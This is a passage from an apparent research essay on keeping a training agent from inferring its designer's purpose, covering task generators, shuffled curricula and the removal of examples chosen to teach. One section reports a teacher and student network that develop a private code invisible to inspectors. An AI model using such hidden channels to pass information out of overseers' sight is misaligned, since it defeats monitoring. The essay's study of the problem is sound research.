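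This seems a good model for a filter in a blinded design because it can run before training starts and never uses information about the learner. The surviving families still share a regularity, in that they all reward adaptation, but any designer of a meta-learner would want that.

### A hundred billion tasks from a short list

The number of tasks a generator can produce is a poor guide to how well it hides its designer's purpose. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a generator built to give AI agents practice in inventing machine learning algorithms. Each task belongs to a field, such as image classification. The agent receives a working program in which it can write some of the modules, such as the formula that scores the model's errors. It can experiment on some datasets, and its algorithm is then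 tested on others that it hasn't seen.

For a field with m modules, d datasets and b versions of the underlying program, the number of tasks is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

The 2 is the number of ways to start (from blank modules or from standard ones), and the 3 is the number of possible aims (best performance, least energy or least time). At least one module must be open, which leaves 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. Each dataset can be used for practice, used for the final test, or left out, which gives 3ᵈ arrangements. Of these, 2ᵈ have no practice set and 2ᵈ have no test set. The one arrangement with neither set belongs to both groups, so subtracting both groups removes it twice, and the formula adds 1 back.

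DiscoGen has 99,299,115,384 tasks, and 98 per cent of them come from one field, in which several agents learn together. That field has 6 modules, 17 datasets and 2 versions of the program, for which the formula gives 97,431,783,120 tasks. Language modelling supplies only 4,200. Each further dataset nearly triples a field's count, so the whole total comes from only 14 fields, with 60 modules and 97 datasets between them.

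Picking one task from the largest field takes about 36 random bits, which carry no information about anyone's aims. But the list does, and every task reveals part of it. After a few dozen tasks, an agent would almost certainly notice that somebody wanted better learning algorithms, and another billion tasks from the same list would only confirm this.

The designer also has to choose the proportions of different tasks. If the generator drew evenly from all tasks, language modelling would come up about once in 24 million draws. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the field first and then a task within it. That makes sense for training, but people then decide how often each field appears. Giving all fields equal shares probably reveals less about the designer's purpose than adjusting the shares by preference.

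Using more varied tasks seems to weaken the imprint of each one. In one experiment, a language model revised an agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. On unseen datasets from held-out fields, the agent's rating rose from 983 with one task to 1024 with 30, although the margins of error overlap. The instructions written from few tasks focused on the details of those tasks, while those written from 30 contained broader advice about discovery and machine learning. This would only partly hide a designer's purpose, because the traces of particular tasks faded but the field remained obvious. The experiment tuned a prompt rather than training a network, so it is only indirect evidence of what a learner would absorb.

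### Letting chance write the rules

A designer can do without the list by generating random programs and using their output as the tasks. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict such output symbol by symbol. They wanted the networks to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. It is a Bayesian mixture like the one that learned the maze settings, but its hypotheses include everything a computer could generate. No computer can carry it out exactly, but in principle a network with unlimited capacity and enough random programs to learn from would approach it.

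The programs were in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions for moving along a strip of memory, changing the number stored there, looping and printing. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. The researchers then tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The transformers showed a small gain in accuracy, so some of what they had learned transferred.

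Most random programs do very little, and only about 1 in 5,000 produced output that was not plainly regular. At that rate, 64 million programs would yield about 13,000 interesting sequences. The researchers fitted a second sampler to the interesting programs by recording which instructions tended to follow which. This raised the share of interesting programs from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent, but they had not yet retrained their networks on the second sampler's output.

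They also proved that a generator can favour some programs in this way and remain universal, under mild conditions that include giving every program some chance of appearing. This is reassuring about what a learner could eventually predict, but it doesn't help much with hiding a purpose, because a designer's preferences can show in how often each program appears even if none is ruled out. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs need not favour the tasks people care about, and plan to adjust the sampling towards output that suits those tasks. The adjustment would put human purposes back into the generator's settings, which is why it would probably improve transfer.

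In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) used small neural networks with random weights in place of programs. These networks turn random characters into partly predictable sequences, many of which then pass through further random networks to gain more structure. A transformer trained on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long, predicted Wikipedia text, a German book and computer code better than chance, without having seen any human writing. On these it also beat a simple model that counts which characters follow which in the same passage. The counting model won on most of the artificial test sets, and the transformer failed to master even the simple task of predicting sequences made of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

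Bloem then trained the transformer further on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system. It reached roughly the same final performance as a network without the random training, about a million sequences sooner. Saving those million real sequences took twenty million artificial ones, so the random training is worthwhile only if the resulting transformer is reused many times.

The first stage is attractive for someone who wants to keep facts about people out of training. Bloem observes that a model trained only on randomly generated data cannot contain private information or social biases taken from data. But he admits that "universal" slightly overstates what his generator achieves. He also tuned his settings on validation data that included Wikipedia and computer code. If this tuning affected the generator, its settings carry a little information about what he hoped to predict.

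Hand-picked programs have so far worked better than random ones, but they reveal more of the designer's purpose. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences from simple algorithms. Some sorted numbers or removed duplicates, others produced balanced brackets, and one simulated a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The models then trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics. About 2 million artificial tokens (the units of text a model reads) were enough for a clear improvement, although the ordinary datasets held between 655 million and 1.6 billion. More artificial data did not always help.

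With this start, the models reached the usual loss with 55 per cent of the ordinary data for English text, 67 per cent for code and 86 per cent for mathematics. The saving in mathematics took about 10 million artificial tokens. Keeping only certain layers from the first stage and resetting the others lowered the figure for English to 42 per cent. The improvements persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even in the best case, the models still needed a large part of the usual human material, in which a learner could find plenty of evidence about people.

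The choice of algorithm made a great difference. Training on balanced brackets raised small models' accuracy at finding an item in a long list from about 10 to 98 per cent, while the row of cells helped with addition. Shuffling the symbols within the sequences removed the benefit, which suggests that it came from the sequences' structure. For their larger experiments, Jiang and colleagues used the three algorithms that did best in earlier trials on English text and code. This is sensible engineering, but a learner that knew which algorithms suit which skills could infer from the algorithms which skills the designer wanted.

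### The price of a broad family

A broader generator suits more purposes, so it reveals less about which one its designer had, but the learner spends more of its training on tasks that don't help. Some are trivial, like most of the random programs. Others are too hard. In DiscoGen, the best of three language models produced working code in 71 per cent of attempts with one module open and 40 per cent with all of them open, though each test task was solved by at least one model. Still others teach skills the designer has no use for. Keeping only the tasks on which the learner makes progress would reduce the waste, but the designer's wishes would then influence the selection of tasks again.

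Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much breadth can cost a learner that predicts its tasks. Let w be the probability that training draws a particular task, so that an ideal mixture predictor's extra loss on it is at most log₂ 1/w bits. A real network falls short of the ideal by some amount η, measured in bits per sequence and averaged over all the tasks. Its extra loss on the particular task is then at most about

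1.6 × (log₂ 1/w + η/w).

The second term sharply raises the limit on a network's extra loss when a task is rare. Suppose a network is 0.1 bits worse than the ideal predictor on average. If one task in a thousand is the one the designer needs, the ideal predictor loses at most 10 extra bits on it, while the network can lose up to about 174. If the designer hides the same task among a million others, the ideal predictor's limit only doubles to 20 bits, but the network's rises to about 158,000.

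A network can do badly on a rare task without much effect on its average loss, so training puts little pressure on it to improve there. Li and Teng show that for infinitely many tasks, some network with the same average shortfall does this badly, up to a constant factor. But these are worst cases, and the additional error is only on the order of η when averaged over tasks in the proportions used for training. A network may well do better on a rare task that resembles common ones. A warehouse maze has much in common with other mazes and very little with the output of a random program, which is a good reason to limit the generator to mazes.

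A related result applies when a designer trains a network on a broad mixture of tasks and then uses it on only part of that mixture. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. If warehouse mazes make up 1 per cent of the firm's training stream but all of the agent's later work, C is 100, and the effect of the network's imperfections can be up to 100 times as large. Li and Teng therefore argue for giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. This is good advice for performance, but following it reveals the designer's purpose through the proportions of tasks in the data.

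Diluting the important tasks also does little by itself to hide them. If 1 per cent of a million mazes have aisles, the agent meets 10,000 mazes with aisles and can learn that share as reliably as any other setting. Breadth reduces the leak only if designers with other purposes would have chosen the same mixture. If a hospital and a game studio would have included no mazes with aisles, the 1 per cent still points to the parcel firm, even though the firm added 990,000 other mazes.

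Even with random programs, somebody has to pick the programming language, the limits on size and running time and, in practice, a filter for output worth learning from. The random numbers also normally come from an algorithm that somebody selected.

The firm can make these choices independent of its purpose. The simplest way is to adopt a generator that other people published for their own reasons and leave its settings unchanged. If 16 such generators are available, the stream can reveal at most 4 bits about the firm's purpose, however many decisions the generators' creators made. The firm would have to avoid trying all 16 and then adjusting the best one. The agent would also eventually need some practice on warehouse layouts, which the firm could leave to a final stage. The experiments with language models suggest that this stage might not be short, since the models still needed roughly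 half to nine-tenths of their ordinary data after the artificial start. However, an agent that had already practised on mazes would have less to catch up on.

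## Shuffling the order of tasks

Once the firm has a generator, it still has to choose the order in which the agent meets the mazes. The order of a million different mazes can hold up to about 18.5 million bits of information, although a planner who follows a short rule such as "smallest first" uses only a few.

To see what a shuffle removes, split the task stream T into its contents M (which mazes it includes and how often each occurs) and their order O. The leak about the purpose G then has two parts:

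I(G;T) = I(G;M) + I(G;O|M).

The second part is what the order adds for someone who already knows the contents. If random numbers unrelated to the purpose set the order, all arrangements of the same mazes are equally likely whatever the firm wants, so this part is zero. Shuffling doesn't change the first part, which includes what the aisles reveal.

### Four ways to randomize the order

In a full shuffle, the firm makes all its mazes first and then puts them in random order. This hides any plan in the order but doesn't change how often each kind of maze appears. If the agent goes through the list more than once, the shuffle also creates a slight pattern, because every maze comes up exactly once in each pass. An agent with a good enough memory could work out that the list is finite, though this has nothing to do with parcels.

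With independent draws, the program picks each maze afresh, with the same probabilities throughout. A million draws from a list of a million mazes would miss about 368,000 of them and repeat many others. The frequencies are only approximate, but over so many draws the share of mazes with aisles hardly changes. The main advantage is that the firm never needs a finished list, so nobody can look through one and tidy it up.

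A firm that wants some of the benefit of a curriculum may shuffle tasks only within stages. For example, it could use grids up to 12 squares wide in the first stage and wider ones in the second. The agent can't detect the staging during the first stage, because it hasn't yet seen a wide grid. It can detect it soon after the switch, because a full shuffle of 20 narrow and 20 wide grids would put all the narrow ones first only about once in 138 billion shuffles.

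How much such a boundary reveals about the purpose depends on the tasks before and after it. Many designers would order tasks from small to large, so that order reveals little about parcels. The last stage is usually more revealing, because people tend to finish with the tasks they care about. If the firm trains the agent on a borrowed generator first and saves warehouse layouts for the end, the agent gets no hint of a warehouse before the boundary and an obvious one after it. Scattering the same layouts through the whole stream would remove the boundary, but the agent would start learning about aisles almost at once. Saving them for a final stage seems better if the firm wants to test the agent before it learns anything about warehouses.

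The remaining option is a random order over a growing pool. Training starts with a randomly chosen part of a list, and the rest joins later. Suppose the firm has 100,000 mazes and runs 10 million attempts, using only 20,000 of the mazes for the first 80 per cent of the attempts. Each of those mazes comes up about 420 times in all, and each of the others about 20 times. The favoured mazes were picked at random, so they have nothing in common that could reveal the designer's purpose. The schedule itself is easy to see, both from the counts and from the sudden arrival of unfamiliar mazes. Shuffling the finished stream would remove the sudden arrival but leave the uneven counts. A schedule fixed in advance shows that somebody planned a gradual start. If people enlarge the pool whenever the agent does well, the schedule also depends on the agent's results.

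### Image classifiers that saw everything a hundred times

For several years, the best evidence suggested that shuffling does not harm learning. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 networks to classify small photographs and pictures of food. They scored each image's difficulty by how often other networks that had not trained on it classified it correctly. Then they tried 180 schedules for the size of the pool of training images, each with the easy images first, the hard images first, or a random order. They compared the results with 540 ordinary training runs on the full data.

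At the usual length of training, about 100 passes through the data, no order did significantly better than ordinary training. Some schedules looked better than the average ordinary run, but that advantage disappeared once Wu and colleagues accounted for the number of schedules they had tried. A random order had the best average on one of the two main image sets.

They also found a likely reason. Networks of similar design learned the images in much the same order even when the training data arrived at random, and putting easy images first hardly changed that order.

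Easy-first order beat ordinary training when training was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760, and it helped more at 352 steps. At 352 steps, drawing images in random order from a growing pool also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of images. Easy-first order also helped a lot when 20 to 80 per cent of the labels were wrong. But at two of the four noise levels, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images, so they helped by leaving out bad data rather than by changing the order.

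### Language models that read their text once

A language model usually sees each passage of its training text only once, so it can't return to a passage it failed to learn from. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models to find out whether this makes order matter more. Most had 0.5 billion parameters and read 10 billion tokens of web text. The researchers ordered the text by six measures of difficulty, including its length, how varied its vocabulary was and how well it compressed. Some models read the text in strictly sorted order, some read text that shifted gradually from easy to hard, and some went through ten rounds that each ran from easy to hard.

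The better arrangements reached the random baseline's best score in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps, though the 45 per cent figure is for reaching only 99.5 per cent of that score. A designer who insisted on a full shuffle would therefore need roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as many steps for about the same result. The lead was largest in the early and middle parts of training and had often shrunk by the end. It lasted longer when training began with sorted text and then switched to shuffled text. The best model trained this way finished 3.5 per cent ahead of the baseline after 20 billion tokens, and about 3.1 per cent ahead after 100 billion.

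With so many arrangements, some would look good by chance. Zhang and colleagues reran six of the strongest twice more, starting again from the data sampling, and the gains persisted on average.

Their most useful experiment for judging a shuffle was a control. In three cases where a model's performance had peaked early, they shuffled the text it had been trained on up to that point and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the text, but worse than the one trained on the same text in its original order. So the arrangement had worked partly by leaving out the hardest text and partly through the order itself. Shuffling removes only the benefit of the order. The selection of text remains, along with whatever it reveals about the designer's purpose.

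In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same passages, 300 billion tokens in total, either shuffled or sorted by one of three properties: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are.

In the smallest models, random order made training less stable. The signal that guides each update was noisier in models of up to 70 million parameters, and the random-order loss began to rise again late in training. The final layer of models with up to 160 million parameters also showed signs of running out of capacity, which the sorted orders largely avoided. These differences were smaller in models with 410 million parameters. They were hard to see in the first 60 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed them.

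Putting varied verbs last raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but did not raise it in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the order of the verb curriculum, most of its advantage in accuracy disappeared, so the benefit depended on the direction of the sorting.

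The result most relevant to hiding a purpose is that sorting the text by word frequency unintentionally changed the order of subjects too. More computer code came near the beginning, more medical abstracts near the middle and more general web pages near the end, whereas under random order the mixture of sources stayed close to constant throughout. Similarly, if the firm's aisles fit only into wide grids, sorting its mazes by size would also hold back every warehouse-like maze until late in training. Elgaar and Amiri did not study what a model could infer from such a schedule, and the other experiments on order measured only speed, accuracy or stability.

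### Planned tasks compared with random ones

The choice of tasks can produce an effect that looks like an effect of their order. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026), a fire engine has to cross an 8-by-8 grid without entering a burning square. An agent trained only on the hardest map never learned to cross it. Liu and David wrote a program that altered this map to produce five easier ones, and trained an agent on all six from easiest to hardest. For comparison, they trained 30 agents on random sequences of six maps, then repeated the training with each sequence sorted by difficulty. The table gives the success rates on the hardest map.

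| Maps used in training | 10,000 steps per map | 50,000 steps per map | 100,000 steps per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated curriculum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random sequences | 10% | 47% | 63% |
| The same random sequences, sorted by difficulty | 13% | 43% | 63% |

The gap between the first two rows probably came from the maps rather than their order. Sorting the random sequences never changed their success by more than 4 percentage points, and it made them slightly less successful at 50,000 steps. The program derived all the generated maps from the target, so a route that worked on one had a good chance of working on the next. Measuring the effect of order would have required running the generated maps in a shuffled order too, which Liu and David did not do.

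A firm therefore can't hide the purpose of such a curriculum by shuffling its tasks, because six variations on one warehouse reveal that warehouse in any order.

Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) did keep the material the same in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*. They trained a language model to write programs that define image classifiers, using example programs that started out nearly alike and became more varied. They then ran five of the training steps in a random order. Each round's score was the share of 15 generated programs that worked, multiplied by the best accuracy among them.

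At four of the five steps, the best score under random order matched or beat the curriculum's, to within 0.001. At the remaining step, it was 0.258, against 0.322 under the curriculum. Random order also produced one round in which none of the 15 programs worked, which never happened under the curriculum. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that planned order makes training more reliable without raising the best scores. They may be right, but they tried only one random order, once, so the single failed round could easily be chance. Average scores favoured the curriculum at only three of the five steps.

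### Forgetting, and orders that win by luck

Planned order can also do harm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, report 761 training runs on language models learning competition mathematics. In one set of comparisons, a model learned two skills, such as algebra and calculus, either one after the other or mixed together. Mixing raised the two accuracies by a combined 4.8 percentage points and did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. About three-quarters of the difference came from forgetting, as models that learned the skills in sequence lost some of the first while practising the second. A full shuffle would have avoided this and also hidden the order.

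The order of the skills made little reliable difference. The largest order effect was 6.2 points, which passed the researchers' own test for a real result. But when they repeated the whole comparison twice, the first repeat showed an effect of 1.0 point in the same direction and the second showed 1.5 points in the opposite direction.

If several shuffles are equally good, the firm gains nothing lasting by trying them all and keeping the best. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the assumed variation between single runs was 2.3 percentage points. With that much variation, the best of 16 equally good shuffles would beat the worst by about 8 points on average, purely by luck. Keeping the best could also add up to 4 bits to the leak, as could picking a favourite random seed.

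Order had a much larger effect when parts of the data contradicted each other. Chen and colleagues split one set of problems in half and wrote the answers in each half in a different form, such as numerals in one and words in the other. The order hardly changed how many problems the models solved. But models given one half after the other committed to one form more than models given the halves mixed, by 27 or 44 percentage points depending on the pair of forms. Labelling each problem with the form to use removed the effect. A designer whose tasks conflict can therefore influence which ones prevail by putting the preferred ones last, and shuffling removes that influence. Labelling the tasks would also remove it, but the labels then become part of what the learner sees.

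### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the learner sees each task. The image classifiers saw every picture about 100 times, so it hardly mattered which came first. The language models saw each example only once, so their early progress depended more on the order. Training length also matters. Planned order helped the image classifiers only in very short runs. It gave most of the language models an early lead that later shrank, but in the smallest models the weakness of random order appeared only after a very long run.

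Some of the reported gains come from changing what the learner sees rather than the order. Examples include skipping mislabelled images, leaving out difficult text and deriving every map from the target. A designer could keep those changes and still shuffle. The remaining differences are often no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and few of the studies measured that variation well.

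The firm's agent meets a fresh maze each time, so it is closer to the language models than to the image classifiers. Suppose it can learn only from the smallest of its 16 grid sizes until it has seen 1,000 mazes of that size. A size-sorted curriculum would supply them in the first 1,000 mazes. Random order would take about 16,000, which is 16 times as long but only 1.6 per cent of a stream of a million. The delay is a small share of the stream because easy mazes appear often from the start. If only one maze in 100,000 were easy, the agent would see about 10 of the 1,000 it needs before the stream ended.

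### A worst case: the door with a hundred levers

For some problems, a random stream contains almost no easy tasks. Suppose each maze has a door and 100 levers. The door is open when an even number of five particular levers are down, and the other 95 do nothing. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a parity. There are 75,287,520 possible sets of five levers.

If a fair coin sets each lever, the door is open half the time, both across all mazes and among those where a given lever is up. This is true even for the levers that matter, and knowing the positions of four of the five doesn't help either. A learner that improves its guess gradually, as neural networks do when they train by gradient descent, can't tell when it is getting closer, because nearly right guesses look as bad as completely wrong ones.

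Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, showed that a different first phase can avoid this problem. Suppose that each lever is up 90 per cent of the time. The door is then open in about 70 per cent of the mazes where a given relevant lever is up and about 30 per cent of those where it is down. For an irrelevant lever, both figures are about 66 per cent.

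To work out how many mazes this takes, write +1 for a lever that is up and −1 for one that is down, so that each lever xᵢ has a mean of 0.8. Write y for the door, +1 if it is open and −1 if it is shut. Then y is the product of the five relevant levers. Multiplying y by a relevant lever cancels that lever, since its square is always 1, and leaves a product of four. The covariance between lever and door is therefore

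E[xᵢy] − E[xᵢ]E[y] = 0.8⁴ − 0.8 × 0.8⁵ = 0.4096 − 0.2621 ≈ 0.15.

An irrelevant lever doesn't cancel, so its covariance is 0.8⁶ − 0.8⁶ = 0. With 1,000 mazes, the random error in each estimate is about 0.02. The covariances of the five relevant levers differ from zero by about seven times that amount, so roughly a thousand examples are enough to find them.

A network that trains only on these tilted mazes can still fail on ordinary ones, because it almost never sees a maze with half its levers down. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore switch to fair coins for a second phase. They prove that a simple network trained this way can learn a parity of any even number of levers, using a number of computations that grows as a fixed power of the total number of levers. For gradient learners of limited precision that see only fair coins, the power in the known lower bound rises with the number of relevant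 levers. Cornacchia and Mossel also mention experiments by Abbe and colleagues, in which a curriculum that gradually increased the number of bits set to one of the two values reduced the examples needed to learn parities on small inputs.

The difficulty is specific to gradient-style learners. Each fair-coin maze rules out about half of the remaining combinations, so about 26 mazes contain enough information to reduce 75 million combinations to about one. A program that treats the mazes as simultaneous equations can solve for the five levers from little more than 100 examples. A planned start does not always help gradient learners, either. For any plan with a limited number of phases, Cornacchia and Mossel construct a rule that defeats it by making the relevant levers depend on how many levers are up.

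The comparison also tests more than order, because the curriculum uses mazes that almost never appear in the fair-coin stream. A fair-coin maze has at least 90 of its 100 levers up about once in 65 quadrillion draws. Cornacchia and Mossel acknowledge this difference and leave a comparison on shared data to later work.

The tilted phase is an obvious sign of teaching. While it lasts, the agent might take the raised levers for a feature of the generator, but the sudden change to fair coins shows that something scheduled an easier start. The tilt reveals less about the designer's purpose, because it applies to all 100 levers alike and the designer needn't know which five matter. Shuffling the tilted mazes among an equal number of fair ones would remove the change of phase. The tilted mazes are easy to recognise, so a statistician could pick them out and find the five levers after about 2,000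 mazes instead of 1,000. A network trained by gradient descent might do much worse on the mixture, and the stream would still contain two visibly different kinds of maze.

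## Removing examples chosen to teach

The tilted mazes in the parity problem help the agent without depending on the answer, but most teachers use the answer to pick examples. Shuffling doesn't hide such examples, so a designer who wants to hide their purpose has to stop choosing them, and the agent then has to learn from weaker evidence.

### How teachers and learners allow for each other

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014), Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths describe pedagogical sampling with two equations that Shafto and Goodman first proposed in 2008. In these equations, d stands for the examples, h for a possible rule, and P(h) for the learner's initial belief in that rule, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

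teacher(d|h) ∝ learner(h|d)ᵅ

learner(h|d) ∝ teacher(d|h) × P(h)

In the teacher's equation, the more strongly examples would lead the learner to believe the true rule, the more likely the teacher is to show them. The learner uses Bayes's rule, but with the probability that someone teaching h would show these examples in place of the probability that they would arise by chance. The number α sets how selective the teacher is. At zero she picks at random among examples that fit the rule, and as α grows she increasingly favors the best ones.

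Each equation depends on the other's result. One way to solve them is to start with random examples and apply the two in turn until the answers settle. Suppose a toy squeaks and may also light up, and a child thinks a light is as likely as not. An adult can demonstrate the squeak alone or, if there is a light, both the squeak and the light. She demonstrates only the squeak. An adult who picked demonstrations at random would always do this if the toy had no light and would do it half the time if it had one, so the child's belief that there is no light should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. But a teacher with α = 1 who foresees this would show an existing light three times in four. Seeing only the squeak is then stronger evidence that there is no light, and the belief rises to 4/5. Further rounds give 6/7, then 8/9, and approach certainty. If the adult had set off the squeak by accident, the child would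 have learned nothing about a light, because the accident was equally likely with either toy.

### One threshold and a thousand doors

Suppose the doors in the mazes now come in 1,000 widths instead of 100, numbered from narrowest to widest. If door 413 is the narrowest the agent can fit through, a teacher who knows this can teach the agent this limit by showing it only doors 412 and 413.

A generator that draws doors at random takes 1,500 draws on average to produce both of these doors, 500 to get either one and another 1,000 to get the other. The chance that its first two draws are this pair is 2/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 2 in a million. The pair is therefore 500,000 times as likely to come from a teacher who always shows it, in either order, as from random draws. The agent can work this out without knowing the threshold beforehand, because the pair identifies it. If the agent had started out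 thinking there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a teacher, it would be about 98 per cent sure of one after a single lesson.

The pair teaches quickly because it rules out every other threshold. It is also evidence that the examples were chosen, because only two doors in a thousand can do that and chance rarely picks both. A less selective teacher leaves weaker evidence but also helps the learner less. With α = 1, a threshold near the middle of the range, and a learner who assumes the examples are random, the teacher's equation produces the exact pair only about once in 1,080 lessons, which is still about 460 times as often as chance.

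### What to take out

Besides contrasting pairs such as doors 412 and 413, the firm would have to remove worked examples, hints and conspicuously clean cases. A worked example, such as a recording of a good route through a maze, shows both the solution somebody wanted and how to reach it. A hint might be an arrow on the floor before the correct turning, or a lamp above the only lever that works. A conspicuously clean case might be a maze with bare walls and a single door, where only the door could explain why the agent got through or didn't.

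Losing graded feedback, which awards points for progress, probably slows learning more than losing any other kind of help. Suppose the exit of a maze lies behind ten junctions with two ways each, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. If every right turn earns a point, the agent needs at most ten failures to find the route. If only the exit earns a point, an agent that turns at random reaches it once in 1,024 attempts on average.

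Some researchers define teaching even more broadly. Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017) use a classification with five forms in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture*: letting a learner watch closely, arranging chances to practise, drawing attention to what matters, giving feedback, and instructing directly. Adult meerkats arrange practice when they bring their pups dead scorpions, and later live ones without stings. A firm that deleted its recordings and arrows but kept a set of mazes with the hazards switched off would still be teaching in this sense.

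Uneven help also reveals more. If the firm supplies revealing pairs for door widths but leaves key colours to chance, the agent can infer that somebody particularly wanted it to get through doors.

The safest way to remove examples chosen to teach is to change how the generator picks examples, rather than search the stream for helpful ones and delete them. If a million mazes each open with two random doors, those doors will narrow the threshold to ten possibilities or fewer in about 110 mazes by chance. A stream with no such mazes would show that someone had removed them.

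A generator can also use the answer to choose examples when nobody means to teach. Shafto and colleagues distinguish weak sampling, which draws an example and then labels it, from strong sampling, which draws only from the examples that fit the rule. Suppose the agent gets through all ten doors it meets, and the narrowest is door 600. If the generator drew from all 1,000 doors, this result doesn't favour any threshold up to 600 over another. If it drew only from doors that let the agent through, the result favours a threshold of 600 over one of 200 by a factor of about 1,000, because a threshold of 600 leaves 401 doors to draw from instead of 801, and (801/401)¹⁰ is about 1,000. The firm should therefore draw each width before working out whether the agent fits.

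### How people and programs teach

People who try to teach choose examples much as the equations predict. Shafto and colleagues had 18 students teach the positions of rectangles on a board by marking two points for each, which a computer labelled as inside or outside. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the inside points lay in the corners, and 97 per cent of the outside points lay in the band nearest the edge. When students guessed rectangles from pairs of points, those who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

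Teaching a more complicated rule leaves more complicated traces in the examples. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach a friend four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits". The examples that broke a rule were often near misses, and many looked like edited copies of examples that followed it. One person gave 12345 as a correct string and 1234A as an incorrect one. If a generator draws five-character strings at random from 36 letters and digits, only about one pair in 345,000 will differ in exactly one place.

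On average, one person's examples for one rule fell into 3.27 groups of similar strings, where chance would have given about 5. The groups tended to come in unbroken runs, and 102 of 130 began with a string that fitted the rule. Shuffling would break up the runs, but the strings would still resemble each other, and a learner could notice this before it had any idea of the rule. People also mislabelled 6.6 per cent of their examples, so careless mistakes may be another sign of human teaching.

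The same patterns can appear when no person picks the examples. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained a student network to guess rectangles from ten random points inside them. They then trained a teacher network to convey each rectangle to this student with only two points. The teacher network learned to give points close to opposite corners without being told to. An adaptive curriculum tuned by a program for fast learning could also fill the stream with signs of teaching, even if no employee picks any of the examples.

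Milli and colleagues also trained a teacher and a student together from the start. The student again found the rectangle from two points, but the researchers could see no clear relation between the points and the rectangle. The points were in effect a private code between the two networks. An inspector looking for corners and near misses would find nothing wrong with such examples. If the firm uses a program that adapts to the agent, it should check what information the program uses to pick tasks, because the tasks themselves may look random.

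### Learners that allow for a teacher

Signs of teaching matter more if the learner uses them. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) points out that in most research on curricula the learner does not reason about the teaching, whereas in cooperative inference the teacher and learner reason about each other. Ouyang and Frank built a cooperative learner that judged a rule by how likely a human teacher of that rule would be to give the examples, as estimated from examples that real people had given. At best it assigned the correct rule a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary learner, though in the worst case the two did equally well. The researchers had limited both learners to a short list of candidate rules, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to harder problems.

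Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, extended the idea to learners that improve by gradient descent. Their models were simple even for the time, mostly linear ones, and the work is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly what a learner can gain. At each step the teacher receives a random batch of 20 examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the right answer. An ordinary learner adjusts to that example and ignores the other 19. The teacher-aware learner also asks what the right answer would have to be for the teacher to prefer this example to the rest. It changes its parameters by

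−ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ),

where g is the gradient for the chosen example, ḡ is the average gradient over the batch (weighted by how likely the teacher was to pick each example), η is the size of the step, and β is how selective the learner takes the teacher to be. If β is zero, this is ordinary gradient descent.

The teacher-aware learner improved faster at regression, classifying images, and inferring rewards from demonstrations, even when it could see only one of the rejected examples. The ordinary learner gained only a little from having a helpful teacher.

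Yuan and colleagues then tried a teacher that always picked the least helpful example. A learner that knew this still learned well, while an ordinary one barely improved. A firm therefore can't hide its teaching by deliberately choosing bad examples, because any choice that depends on the answer carries information about it. In another test, the learner expected help but received random examples, and this expectation brought no benefit. The researchers attribute this to the learner reading too much into the examples. An agent that gets used to teaching early in training might similarly misread random examples later, which is a reason to leave teaching out from the start.

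In these experiments, people built the teacher into the learner's calculations, so the results don't show that an ordinary network would develop the idea of a teacher by itself. It could learn a teacher's habits, though. If every maze began with a pair of doors that revealed the threshold, always with the narrower door first, a meta-learner would learn to infer the threshold as soon as the first door stopped it. It would also save about 10 bits per maze in predicting the second door. But the rule "the next door is one size wider" accounts for the whole saving, and a network can learn that rule without representing anyone who wants it to learn.

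### What the teacher leaves out

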